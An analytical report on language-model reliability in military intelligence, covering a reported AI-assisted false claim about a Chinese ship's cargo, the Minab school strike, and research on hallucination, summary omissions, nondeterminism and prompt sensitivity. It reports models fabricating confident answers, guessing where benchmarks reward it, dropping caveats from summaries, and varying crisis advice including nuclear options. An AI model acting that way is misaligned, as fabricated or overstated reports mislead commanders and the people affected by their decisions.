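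Three senators have since demanded investigations into reported military AI failures, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). A newsletter item that Sommer (2026) reposted identifies them as Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons and says they want inspectors general to have unrestricted access. It says their letter also covers a February strike on a school in Minab, Iran, where the alleged fault was an out-of-date database. An outdated record differs from fabricated intelligence because it was once true. In late October, the senior minority members of two House committees requested a closed briefing on military uses of AI, including the retention of AI-related documents, according to Wilkinson's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026). To reconstruct the ship case, an investigator would need the analyst's prompt,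 the passages the system retrieved, the version of the model and its first answer, much as investigators of a Patriot shootdown need the recorded radar data.

These requests do not confirm the story. The outline is still probably right, because four people described the same sequence and no official is known to have denied it. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is weaker, because it comes from one source and depends on a guess about how Beijing would have responded.

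### The checks that a false track would have met

Air-defense crews know false tracks well, and the 2003 F-18 shootdown began with a convincing one. The ship case differs because few of the usual checks were available at each step.

Engineers can measure a track classifier's error rate in advance because its task never changes, whereas a chatbot accepts any question. None of the accounts mentions a test of this chatbot on the manifests of known ships, and no test program could cover every question that analysts will think of. The analyst had no error rate to use in judging the answer.

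Next, the system merged its sources. To check the result as a Patriot operator checks a label, the analyst would have had to find and read the passage that supported the word "nuclear." Altitude can refute a Patriot label because a climbing aircraft is not diving. The ship's manifest was the closest thing the analyst had to an altitude readout, but a harmless-looking manifest could not refute the system's claim, because a smuggler would take care to write one, and an analyst who already suspected the ship would treat innocent paperwork as a sign of concealment.

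The analyst then accepted the answer. A ghost that interference creates on one radar often does not appear on another radar watching the same sky, and the Navy has several sailors identify each track. The accounts of the ship case mention neither a second source for the claim nor a second analyst. Chatbot users often accept answers without checking them. Defense One (2026) reported Wharton business school research in which people using language models spent less and less time checking results, a pattern the researchers call "cognitive surrender". They did not study intelligence analysts, who are trained to doubt their sources, so the finding makes the lapse less surprising but does not explain it.

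The ship report then circulated. Air-defense units also pass tracks to one another, and a wrong label can spread that way, but a unit that receives a track can often find the object on its own radar. Officers who received the ship report could not look inside the hull, and many readers presumably lacked access to the intercepts, so they could pass the claim on without any way to test it.

The boarding would have been the last check. In this respect the case was safer than a missile launch, because the boarding party would have opened the containers and found out what was in them, but only during an armed operation against a Chinese ship in the middle of a war.

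### What the standard format did

According to Ynet, the analyst's report was in a format that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, likewise writes that the familiar format apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

Readers have good reason to trust the format. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires American intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and separate what a source reported from what they infer. An officer who saw these elements in a report could once assume fairly safely that somebody had done the analysis, since writing such a report took nearly as much effort as the analysis itself. A language model can produce all of them in seconds, whether or not anyone has done the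 analysis, so their presence is now much weaker evidence of that work.

The analyst may well have shown automation bias, but the commanders further along could not have, at least in the usual sense, because they apparently did not know that an automated aid was involved. Officials discovered that AI had helped generate the report only when they looked into it. The commanders trusted their own institution's paperwork, as they had to do every day. Air-defense research had little reason to consider people who over-rely on an aid without knowing it exists, because a Patriot crew always knows that a machine put the symbol on the screen. Hawley's advice that crews should learn from experience when to trust a system assumes that they know which system they are using.

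The second use of AI, which turned the chatbot's first answer into a formal report, may also have removed any warnings in that answer, such as the word "possibly". CNN's account leaves open whether this happened.

Labeling every report that AI helped to write would have given the commanders some information, but the label would become less informative as more people used AI. The Pentagon team that must run every product through AI at least once would have to label everything. A note recording what the AI did would be more useful, because it would show whether the AI had produced a finding or only corrected its grammar.

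### Why models fabricate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of fabrication. It attributes the problem partly to early training on text and partly to how developers score models afterwards.

A language model can learn facts that follow a pattern, as English spelling mostly does, but it has to have seen an arbitrary fact, preferably often, to know it. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a birthday, which can't be worked out from anything else about a person. They prove a lower bound on the error rate for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The cargo of one ship in one week is also an arbitrary fact, and it will usually not be in the training text at all.

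Gaps in a language model's knowledge would do less harm if the model answered "I don't know" when it was unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing instead. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right therefore has an expected score of $p$ if it guesses and 0 if it declines to answer. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever $p$ is above 0, so developers who tune their models to do well on these tests end up with models that guess.

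Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The test-setter picks a confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 40% sure would score 0.4 on average by guessing on an ordinary test. Under the new rule it would score 0.4 − 0.6 × 9, or −5, and should decline. An intelligence staff that might board a ship on the strength of the answer would want a high threshold. Students' exams and most AI benchmarks in effect set it at zero.

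Figures that OpenAI published alongside the paper fit this account. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini almost never declined to answer, and it got 24% right and 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined about half the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A conventional accuracy ranking would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many false answers.

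The explanation is strongest for short questions with one right answer. The analyst asked for a judgment from several partial sources, and a model can get such a judgment wrong without guessing at any single fact. But the model could also have answered "the manifest does not show this", and a model whose training rewarded attempting an answer would be less likely to do so.

### What source documents fix, and how much is left

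Retrieval reduces fabrication but does not end it because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, the same scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing decisive. A model can also misread the right passage or combine passages that should be kept separate. The chatbot in the ship case had material on the manifest and still got the cargo wrong.

The best-known measurements come from law, where the market for such tools is large and answers can be looked up. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve real cases and statutes. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support what they said, between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4, working without retrieval, did so 43% of the time. A real source that does not support the claim is particularly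 awkward for a staff officer, because the citation makes the claim look checked until someone opens the document.

Language models add unsupported claims even when summarizing a single document, which should be easier because they don't have to find anything. Vectara, a search software company, publishes a leaderboard of how often this happens. On its older set of short articles, the best models had rates of around 1%. After Vectara moved to longer, more technical documents in late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then among the strongest models available, added unsupported claims in 13.6% of its summaries, while the small, cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 3.3%. Vectara grades the summaries with its own model, which also makes mistakes, and some of the additions may be true or trivial. Still, the ranking suggests that a model's general ability is a poor guide to whether it will keep to a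 document.

The legal tools date from 2024 and the summarizers from 2025. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* is probably right that newer models invent less and that older, cheaper ones invent the most. Better models alone do not solve the problem, because use is growing too. If each of the two million people who used GenAI.mil in one September week had asked for a single summary, and 1% of the summaries contained an invented claim, there would have been 20,000 such summaries. Most would concern travel forms and training schedules and do little damage, but readers would struggle to tell any of them from the other 1,980,000, which look the same.

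Fabricated reports look like real ones because a model that favors likely text tends to invent things that could well be true. Users then filter out the clumsy fabrications and pass the plausible ones up the chain of command. A Chinese ship carrying nuclear components through the Middle East during a war with Iran, for example, is what an intelligence staff would be looking for.

Asking a model the same question several times is one easy way to expose a fabricated answer. Kalai and colleagues asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Such disagreement serves as a check, as a second radar does in air defense. Repeating the question works less well when the error comes from the documents, because every run reads the same misleading passage, and another company's model may repeat the error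 too.

### People did stop the operation

A defender of the present arrangements can reply that the system worked, because an analyst made a mistake, other people checked, and the ship sailed on. The Maritime Executive takes roughly this view, treating the error as a misuse of resources since officials caught it in time.

People also raise false alarms without software. In 1993 the United States insisted that the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until inspectors in Saudi Arabia opened its containers and found none of the chemicals. Judging how much to blame the chatbot for the 2026 scare requires knowing how often analysts raised such scares on their own. Nobody has published that figure, or the number of good leads that the same chatbots have turned up.

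The reply is weaker than it seems because it depends on the share of such errors that people catch, and we can infer almost nothing about that share from one caught error. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, and the public has heard about this one because somebody stopped it.

The ship was also an unusually favorable case for human checking. A cargo vessel takes days to cross a sea, while a Patriot crew has seconds or minutes. Boarding a Chinese ship is a grave act, and grave acts attract senior attention. Most of the claims that pass through a staff attract none. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the subject, says in an interview with GZERO Media (2026) that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them, and that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Suppose that the kind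 of close reading that saved the ship takes half an hour. Doing it for 5,000 targets would take 2,500 hours of work a day, or more than 300 people on eight-hour shifts. (Processing a target does not mean striking it, so a staff could reserve the close reading for the ones it means to hit, provided that the software picked out the right ones.)

Officials caught the error by going back to the underlying intelligence, which repeated the work the chatbot was supposed to save. They did so only after aircraft were in the air, and the check seems to have depended on people outside the analyst's own chain of work. Schuler, citing CNN, notes that military and intelligence organizations use different systems under different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. None of the accounts explains why the officials checked. If a rule required someone to reopen the sources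 before any boarding, other commands could copy it and apply it earlier, when a report goes out. One officer's unease about a surprising claim would be much harder to reproduce, especially when the next false report is less surprising.

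## Omissions in summaries of long intelligence reporting

The officials who called off the boarding knew what to check because they had a startling claim in front of them. If the chatbot had instead summarized forty reports on the ship and left out the one showing that the cargo was harmless, every line of the summary could have been true, and a careful reader would have found nothing in it to question.

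A summary omission occurs when a summary leaves out something in the source that the reader needed. Air-defense researchers use "omission" for a different failure, the operator omission error, in which an operator does nothing because the aid has raised no alert. In that case the track is still on the screen, and an operator who scans the display can find it. Information missing from a summary leaves "no output span to inspect", as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) write in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, so a reader cannot tell from the summary alone that something was left out.

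Readers also tend to treat an omission as evidence of absence. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) explains when this is justified. A person missing from an exclusion list is not excluded if the list is complete, but if it might be incomplete, the right answer is "unknown". Radar engineers can map the sky that a radar covers, so an empty sector on the screen is evidence that no aircraft is there. A summary includes only what the model kept, so if it mentions no civilians near a building, the reader can't tell whether the original reporting did.

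### Where the losses come from

Some omissions depend on where a fact appears in the input. Language models often use material at the beginning or end of a long text better than material in the middle, an effect called "lost in the middle". *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that this effect appears consistently until the input fills about half of the context window. Beyond that point, models gradually lose their advantage on early material, and near the limit they do best with whatever comes last. Staff should therefore expect a summary to omit different reports when the input fills a fifth of the window than when it fills nine-tenths.

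According to *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), a fact's chance of reaching a summary of many documents can depend on where its document appears in the input. Intelligence reports often accumulate in order of arrival, which has little to do with their importance.

Summaries' bias toward the beginning of their sources may be modest. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries with the beginning, middle and end of their sources. Average similarity ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning and from 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle, and only about 4% to 8% of summaries favored the beginning over the middle by a margin of 5% or more. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that the pattern differs between models and tasks, and cites work in which it became marginal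 in practical retrieval systems. A staff can easily test its own assistant by shuffling the reports and comparing the summaries.

Compression also causes losses, because qualifiers are easy to cut from a sentence that still reads well without them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured this with 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific abstracts and articles. They coded whether a summary broadened a limited finding by dropping the quantity ("most patients in the trial" becomes "patients"), moving a past result into the present tense, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

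DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 stated a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarized them, 65 of its summaries did so after a simple request, and 80 did so after a request that told it to avoid inaccuracies. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. In summaries by Anthropic's Claude models, broad conclusions were little or no more common than in the original texts.

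Some of these changes are harmless, as Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge, and a shift to the present tense is a weak sign of error. In intelligence reporting, losing a quantity matters more than a change of tense. "Two of the nine dockworkers interviewed in March saw soldiers at the pier" and "dockworkers see soldiers at the pier" would lead a commander to different estimates. The second sentence would not count as a fabrication, and a citation check would find a source for it.

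Minority reports are probably at risk of omission for a related reason. If eight reports describe a bridge as intact and one says that its eastern span is cracked, a summarizer that keeps only the main point will describe the bridge as intact. The nearest parallel is in summaries of parliamentary debates, which can leave out a member's contribution. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) tests whether summarizing in stages that follow the debate's structure reduces bias toward certain positions. A debate summary can be checked against the list of speakers, but an intelligence file has no such list of the views that should be included.

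### Twenty facts, two rounds

Small losses add up quickly when a reader needs several facts at once. Suppose that a commander needs 20 facts from a pile of reports, and that each has a probability of 0.95 of surviving into the summary. If the facts survive or fail independently, the probability that all 20 survive is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

Staffs often summarize in stages, because a brigade condenses what its battalions send and a division condenses the brigades' reports. If a second summary of the first treats each remaining fact the same way, a fact has to survive twice, and the probability that all 20 arrive is

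$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13.$$

Suppose a commander needs 20 facts from a report, and an assistant has a 95% chance of keeping each one, independently, every time it summarizes. After two rounds of summarization, about seven summaries in eight would be missing at least one of those facts. To keep all 20 nine times in ten after a single round, the assistant would need about a 99.5% chance of keeping each one.

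Real losses are unlikely to be independent. Without independence, one round of summarizing still loses one fact in 20 on average, but the chance of a complete summary could be anywhere from 0 to 95%. If all 20 facts are in one report that the model either uses in full or ignores, 95% of summaries contain all 20 and the rest contain none. If a length limit always forces out exactly one fact, no summary is complete.

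The facts also won't be equally likely to survive. Suppose 15 of them are main points, which always survive, and five are caveats, which survive 80% of the time. The average is still 95%, and the chance of a complete summary falls only slightly, to 33%, but every lost fact is now a caveat. Unequal chances also reduce the losses in the second round, since a fact that survived the first may be the kind that usually survives.

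Once a summary omits a fact, later summaries made only from that summary cannot restore it except by a lucky guess. *ConCise* (2026) therefore argues against overwriting the summary each round, which loses the earliest facts most. It proposes appending a short conclusion for each round without compressing the earlier ones again, though the text then keeps growing. *MaxIM* (2026) is more hopeful, proving that under its assumptions total loss grows at most in proportion to the number of rounds. Under the same assumptions, a summarizer that loses nothing is possible in principle if the summary has room for everything relevant to the current situation.

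Rewriting can also distort the information it keeps. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) repeatedly fed models their own output, mostly in chains of translations, and compared the results with the original text. Distortion built up faster when the chain included more languages and models. A coalition staff that passes summaries between national systems would be using multiple languages and models.

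### Can a model notice what is missing?

One way to catch omissions is to give a model both the reports and the summary and ask what the summary lacks. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested an easier version of this task in *AbsenceBench*. They removed about a tenth of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and code changes on GitHub, then gave 14 models the original and the shortened copy and asked them to list what was missing. Each pair of texts averaged only about 5,000 tokens, or roughly eight pages.

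Fu and colleagues scored the answers by F1, a measure that reaches 100% only if a model lists every missing item and nothing else. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on, averaged 71.2%. It did well on numbers (95.4%) and poetry (87.3%) but scored just 30.9% on code, where no model got above 40%. They then tested three of the models on texts with foreign lines inserted instead of real ones removed. Those models scored around 99.5% on poetry and at least 86.2% on code, so they found inserted lines far more easily than missing ones.

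Fu and colleagues suspect that models overlook omissions because of attention, the mechanism that lets them look back at earlier text, since a missing line leaves nothing to look back at. When the researchers put a placeholder wherever text had been removed, scores rose by 35.7% on average. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a bad sign for staff work, where only one report in forty might be absent.

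These models date from early 2025, and those of late 2026 would very likely do much better. Models can also write a small program that compares two files line by line, which solves this puzzle completely. But such a program can't check a summary against its sources, because a good summary rewords them. The checker has to judge whether the meaning of a source sentence appears anywhere in the summary.

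Karkehabadi and colleagues found that detecting omissions in summaries is still hard. Their method changes one fact in the source and tests whether this reveals that the summary depends on that fact. They tried it with four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 80 matched pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary covered a given fact and the other omitted it. After they corrected for harmless rewording, the method ranked the two summaries correctly only about 59% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They therefore offer it as a supplementary signal.

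Medicine has gone furthest in measuring summary omissions, because hospitals keep both long records and the summaries that clinicians wrote from them. *OmitEHR* (2026) defines an omission as a sentence in a patient's notes that is salient but not covered by the summary. A sentence is salient if a clinician would include its content in the summary, and the system learns to estimate this probability from past summaries. A sentence is covered if the summary states its content directly or reflects it indirectly. The user sets how many candidate omissions to examine. Examining more catches more omissions but takes more reading time, which is the same trade-off between hits and false alarms that radar operators face.

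A military version of the checker would need a set of past summaries worth imitating. Training it on what staffs usually include would teach it their habits, so if staffs have long left out the lone dissenting report, the checker will treat that report as unimportant too.

Asking a model for an overall verdict on a summary seems to be a poor way to find omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an invented consultation in which a critical examination finding appears twice in the doctor's note. A model asked to judge the note as a whole passed it both before and after the researchers deleted the finding. A procedure that checked the note for each fact separately caught the deletion, but it missed the problem when the finding was removed only from the examination and the doctor's conclusion still cited it. An intelligence summary can have the same defect if it states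 an assessment but omits the observation behind it.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US databases listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by late November, so the public account rests largely on unnamed officials.

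To a commander, one reported failure looks like an omission in a summary. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the database the military uses to build its target lists. The people who chose the target never saw that record. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that people reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the entry.

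None of these accounts attributes the loss to a language model. The Decoder reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But a model cannot omit a note it never receives, so even a better summarizer connected to the same databases would have missed the school.

The commanders did have a different warning. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026) relays CNN's report that both of the military's target databases carried notices that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Senior commanders, pressing for targets as the war approached, set the warnings aside. The two accounts are compatible because a general notice that a file is old is easy to override when many files carry it, whereas the analyst's note would have given a reason to check this one.

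Maven's part resembles a traditional operator omission error. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said that some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions. Why they expected this is unclear. When Maven flagged nothing, they could conclude that the record was sound, although Maven apparently had no function for detecting such problems. Palantir says that there is no evidence its software was at fault and that it is not responsible for the underlying data. The company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work says it has caught some anomalies. Users need to know the function's hit rate to judge how much confidence to place in a target it has not flagged.

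### Models against tired staffs

Before the Minab strike, according to sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, human analysts failed to recognize changes in satellite images and missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. The sources think AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more material than the present system does. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, as Torpey notes, so the claim is plausible for a model with access to both, but it is a guess because nobody ran such a system.

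In the best direct comparison, people did better than models. Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 medical articles and compared model summaries with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for physicians. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the original articles. But the comparison included only versions of GPT-4 and DeepSeek, not the Claude models that had done best on abstracts. The human writers were also specialists summarizing one article at a time, whereas a watch officer may have forty reports to read at four in the morning.

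A fair test would start with archived reporting from an exercise or a past operation. Before anyone wrote a summary, a panel of experienced officers would list the facts a commander needed, including caveats and lone dissenting reports. The assistant and officers at the start and end of a night shift would then summarize the file to the same length. Graders who did not know the source of each summary would mark each fact as stated, hinted at or absent. The researchers would also shuffle the order of the reports and put some files through a second round of summary.

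Such a test is feasible. Distinguishing a survival rate of 95% from one of 93% with the usual statistical confidence takes roughly 2,200 facts on each side, or about 110 summaries with 20 facts apiece, and more if facts tend to disappear in clusters. The military would also need to review real operations. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". The military's record on such reviews is poor. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that as of early July nobody had ordered the usual final review of the Minab strike, in which analysts go back through all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace it.

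The test should also record which facts were omitted, because the total alone could mislead. If two tired officers each miss 5% of the facts independently, both will miss a given fact only once in 400 cases, so a second reader recovers most of what the first one missed. A second run of the same model may well omit the same facts, and so may the summaries of every other staff that uses it. A headquarters could therefore miss more facts with an assistant than with two tired officers, even if the assistant omits fewer than either officer does.

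## Whether a language model has a single reliability figure

A test might show that an assistant keeps 95% of the facts a commander needs. Under the approach recommended in research on trust in automation, operators use such figures to decide how much to rely on an aid, checking a poor aid often and a good one seldom. Air-defense engineers could supply the hit and false-alarm rates this requires. A language model also has an error rate on any given set of questions, but that rate may not describe the answers an officer gets later.

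A language model can give different answers about the same facts. Some of the variation is random, because the model samples its text (run-to-run variability), and some comes from how the officer words the question (prompt sensitivity). The supplier can also change the model without telling anybody.

### Right on average and right every time

Suppose two assistants each answer 97% of questions correctly. One always fails on the same 3% of questions, perhaps those that ask for the distance between two grid references. The other has a 3% chance of failing on any question. If officers ask every question four times, the first assistant answers 97% of the questions correctly all four times, while the second does so for only about 89% (0.97⁴). Officers can learn to work around a fixed weakness, as Hawley wanted Patriot crews to do. They can't predict random errors, but asking again will expose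 most of them.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure four aspects of reliability separately from accuracy: consistency across runs, robustness to rewording and faults, predictability of failure, and severity of failures. They tested 15 models on two sets of tasks for AI agents and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their consistency score for a task is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0 and one that always fails scores 1, so the score means little without the accuracy. They also leave safety out of their overall average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average.

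Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and across the variants, their average fell to 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Given several tries, these models solved at least one question in every family, so they had the ability but did not always use it.

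Those figures exaggerate the problem for ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved pictures. A staff can therefore expect better consistency when it uses an assistant for text, but has more reason to worry when it uses one to sort drone video.

### Why the least random setting still varies

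Setting the temperature to zero makes the software pick the likeliest token every time, so the same request should always produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open Chinese model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. He got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged over the physicist's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both correct.

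A language model can give different answers to the same question because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each step, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. When two candidate words have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher. The answer an officer gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

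He rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. On a smaller model, the change lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in another widely available program for running models. A military that runs a model on its own servers could therefore make its answers repeatable by using more computing time. Repeatability matters more for models that reason at length before answering, because, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences in the early tokens can change such a model's chain of reasoning and affect its accuracy.

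If a model's answers were repeatable, an investigator could replay a question and get the original answer, as with recorded radar data, but an officer would still not know what the model would have answered if the question had been worded slightly differently.

### Crisis advice from one run to the next

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) was an early test for this problem in military advice. The researchers asked five models of that period to advise an American president in a crisis over Taiwan, 20 times each per simulation, in their own words. They scored each pair of answers for difference in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Swapping in synonyms produces a score of about 0.08 and changing the meaning about 0.37, so they took 0.25 or more as a sign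 of a real difference. All five models exceeded 0.25 at the usual temperature of 1, and the OpenAI models retested at a temperature of 0.2 still did.

One pair of GPT-4 answers illustrates a high inconsistency score. Both began by recommending diplomacy at the United Nations. One then advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for the time being. The other advised spending $200 million to hurry automated defenses to the naval task force and letting crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia boats. A good adviser might offer either, so inconsistency here is not the same as error. But a president who asked once would not know that the model could as easily have given the other advice. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that answers were more alike when the question concerned a specific incident, probably because fewer responses were sensible.

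In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had models choose answers from a list instead of writing their own. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, the maker of Donovan. They put every question to eight newer models five times at a temperature of 1. For the escalation prompts, the options ranged from doing nothing to using nuclear weapons. Models gave the same answer all five times on 43% of these prompts; the figure was 72% for Gemini and 25% for DeepSeek. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option (usually a threat) in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The team shuffled the options each time, so part of the variation may come from their order, though order had only small effects on escalation.

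The same eight models were almost perfectly consistent on whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, where all five runs agreed on 99% of prompts. A single consistency figure would therefore mislead even for one model. Consistency also did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, chose nuclear use more often than any other, in 1.9% of its answers. The study had no correct answers to compare with, so it does not show which of two conflicting recommendations a staff should believe.

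### The same question in other words

Shrivastava and colleagues also reworded their Taiwan prompt 20 ways without changing its meaning and ran each version at a temperature of zero. The answers varied noticeably, about as much as they had with fixed wording at a temperature of 0.2, but much less than at the usual temperature. Changing the countries and the adviser's role produced larger differences, but an officer who made those changes would be asking a different question.

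Rewording matters much more when it changes how a probability is stated. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights to answer with yes, no or uncertain. They stated the odds in two ways, for instance as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding. The two wordings produced different answers in 32.4% of cases, ranging from 21.6% for Qwen to 63.3% for the small GPT-4o-mini. Reversals from yes to no were rare, at 0.6%. When the odds were given for the bad outcome, the models mostly moved from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain".

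To find out how much of this was chance, Zhang and colleagues repeated identical questions to three of the models. The answers differed in 7.1% of comparisons, against 34.3% between the two wordings. Telling the models to look past the wording cut the changes from 34.2% to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities in every question cut them to 6.7%, about the level of chance variation. Software could add the missing probability before a question reaches the model, so officers would not have to remember to include it. None of the scenarios was military, but intelligence estimates often include odds, and an estimate such as "a 70% chance the bridge will hold" gives only the probability of success.

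Asking the same question repeatedly cannot reveal this kind of error. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports that when models picked the most important genes from the same data under two similar prompts, each prompt gave highly stable results from run to run, but the two prompts gave different results. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have been following a real difference in instructions. An officer who gets the same answer five times from the same wording has ruled out chance, but may easily mistake that for confirmation that the answer is correct.

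### What a hundred test questions are worth

Prompt sensitivity also undermines the test meant to supply the reliability figure. Suppose a test office asks a model *n* questions, all under one prompt, and counts the correct answers. Let *m* be the model's mean accuracy over all the prompts officers might write. If the errors were independent, the variance of the number correct would be *n·m*(1−*m*).

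But a prompt affects many answers at once. One that says "be brief" may cause a model to drop the caveat from all of them. Let *r* be the correlation between any two answers under the same prompt. There are *n*(*n*−1) ordered pairs of answers, and each adds *r·m*(1−*m*) to the variance, which becomes

$$n\,m(1-m)\,[1+(n-1)r].$$

With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.1, the bracket equals 10.9. The test then measures the model's general accuracy about as precisely as 100/10.9, or about nine, independent questions would. If the true accuracy is 90%, most scores would fall between 84 and 96 out of 100 with independent errors, but between about 70 and 100 with correlated errors.

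Asking more questions under the same prompt hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent questions can never exceed 1/*r*, which is ten here. It helps a great deal to use more prompts. If the office spreads the same 100 questions over 20 prompts, five to each, the bracket falls to 1.4 and the test is worth about 71 independent questions. Pollsters make the same correction when they interview several people in one household. Jensen and colleagues likewise treat answers to one scenario as correlated and use their 151 scenarios, rather than some 380,000 responses, as the unit of analysis.

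The result depends heavily on *r*, which nobody appears to have measured for a staff assistant. If the questions are equally hard, a correlation of 0.1 at 90% accuracy means accuracy varies between prompts with a large standard deviation, about 9.5 percentage points. If the standard deviation were only three points, *r* would be 0.01 and the 100 questions would give about as much information as 50 independent ones.

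### Changes that nobody announces

Even a well-designed test measures a model only as it was when tested. Companies let customers choose a numbered version of a model, which suggests that it will stay the same, but customers have had no practical way to check. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap method. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to a model every hour and recorded the probabilities it gave to the first token of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly from request to request, so a statistical test decides whether a shift is larger than the usual noise.

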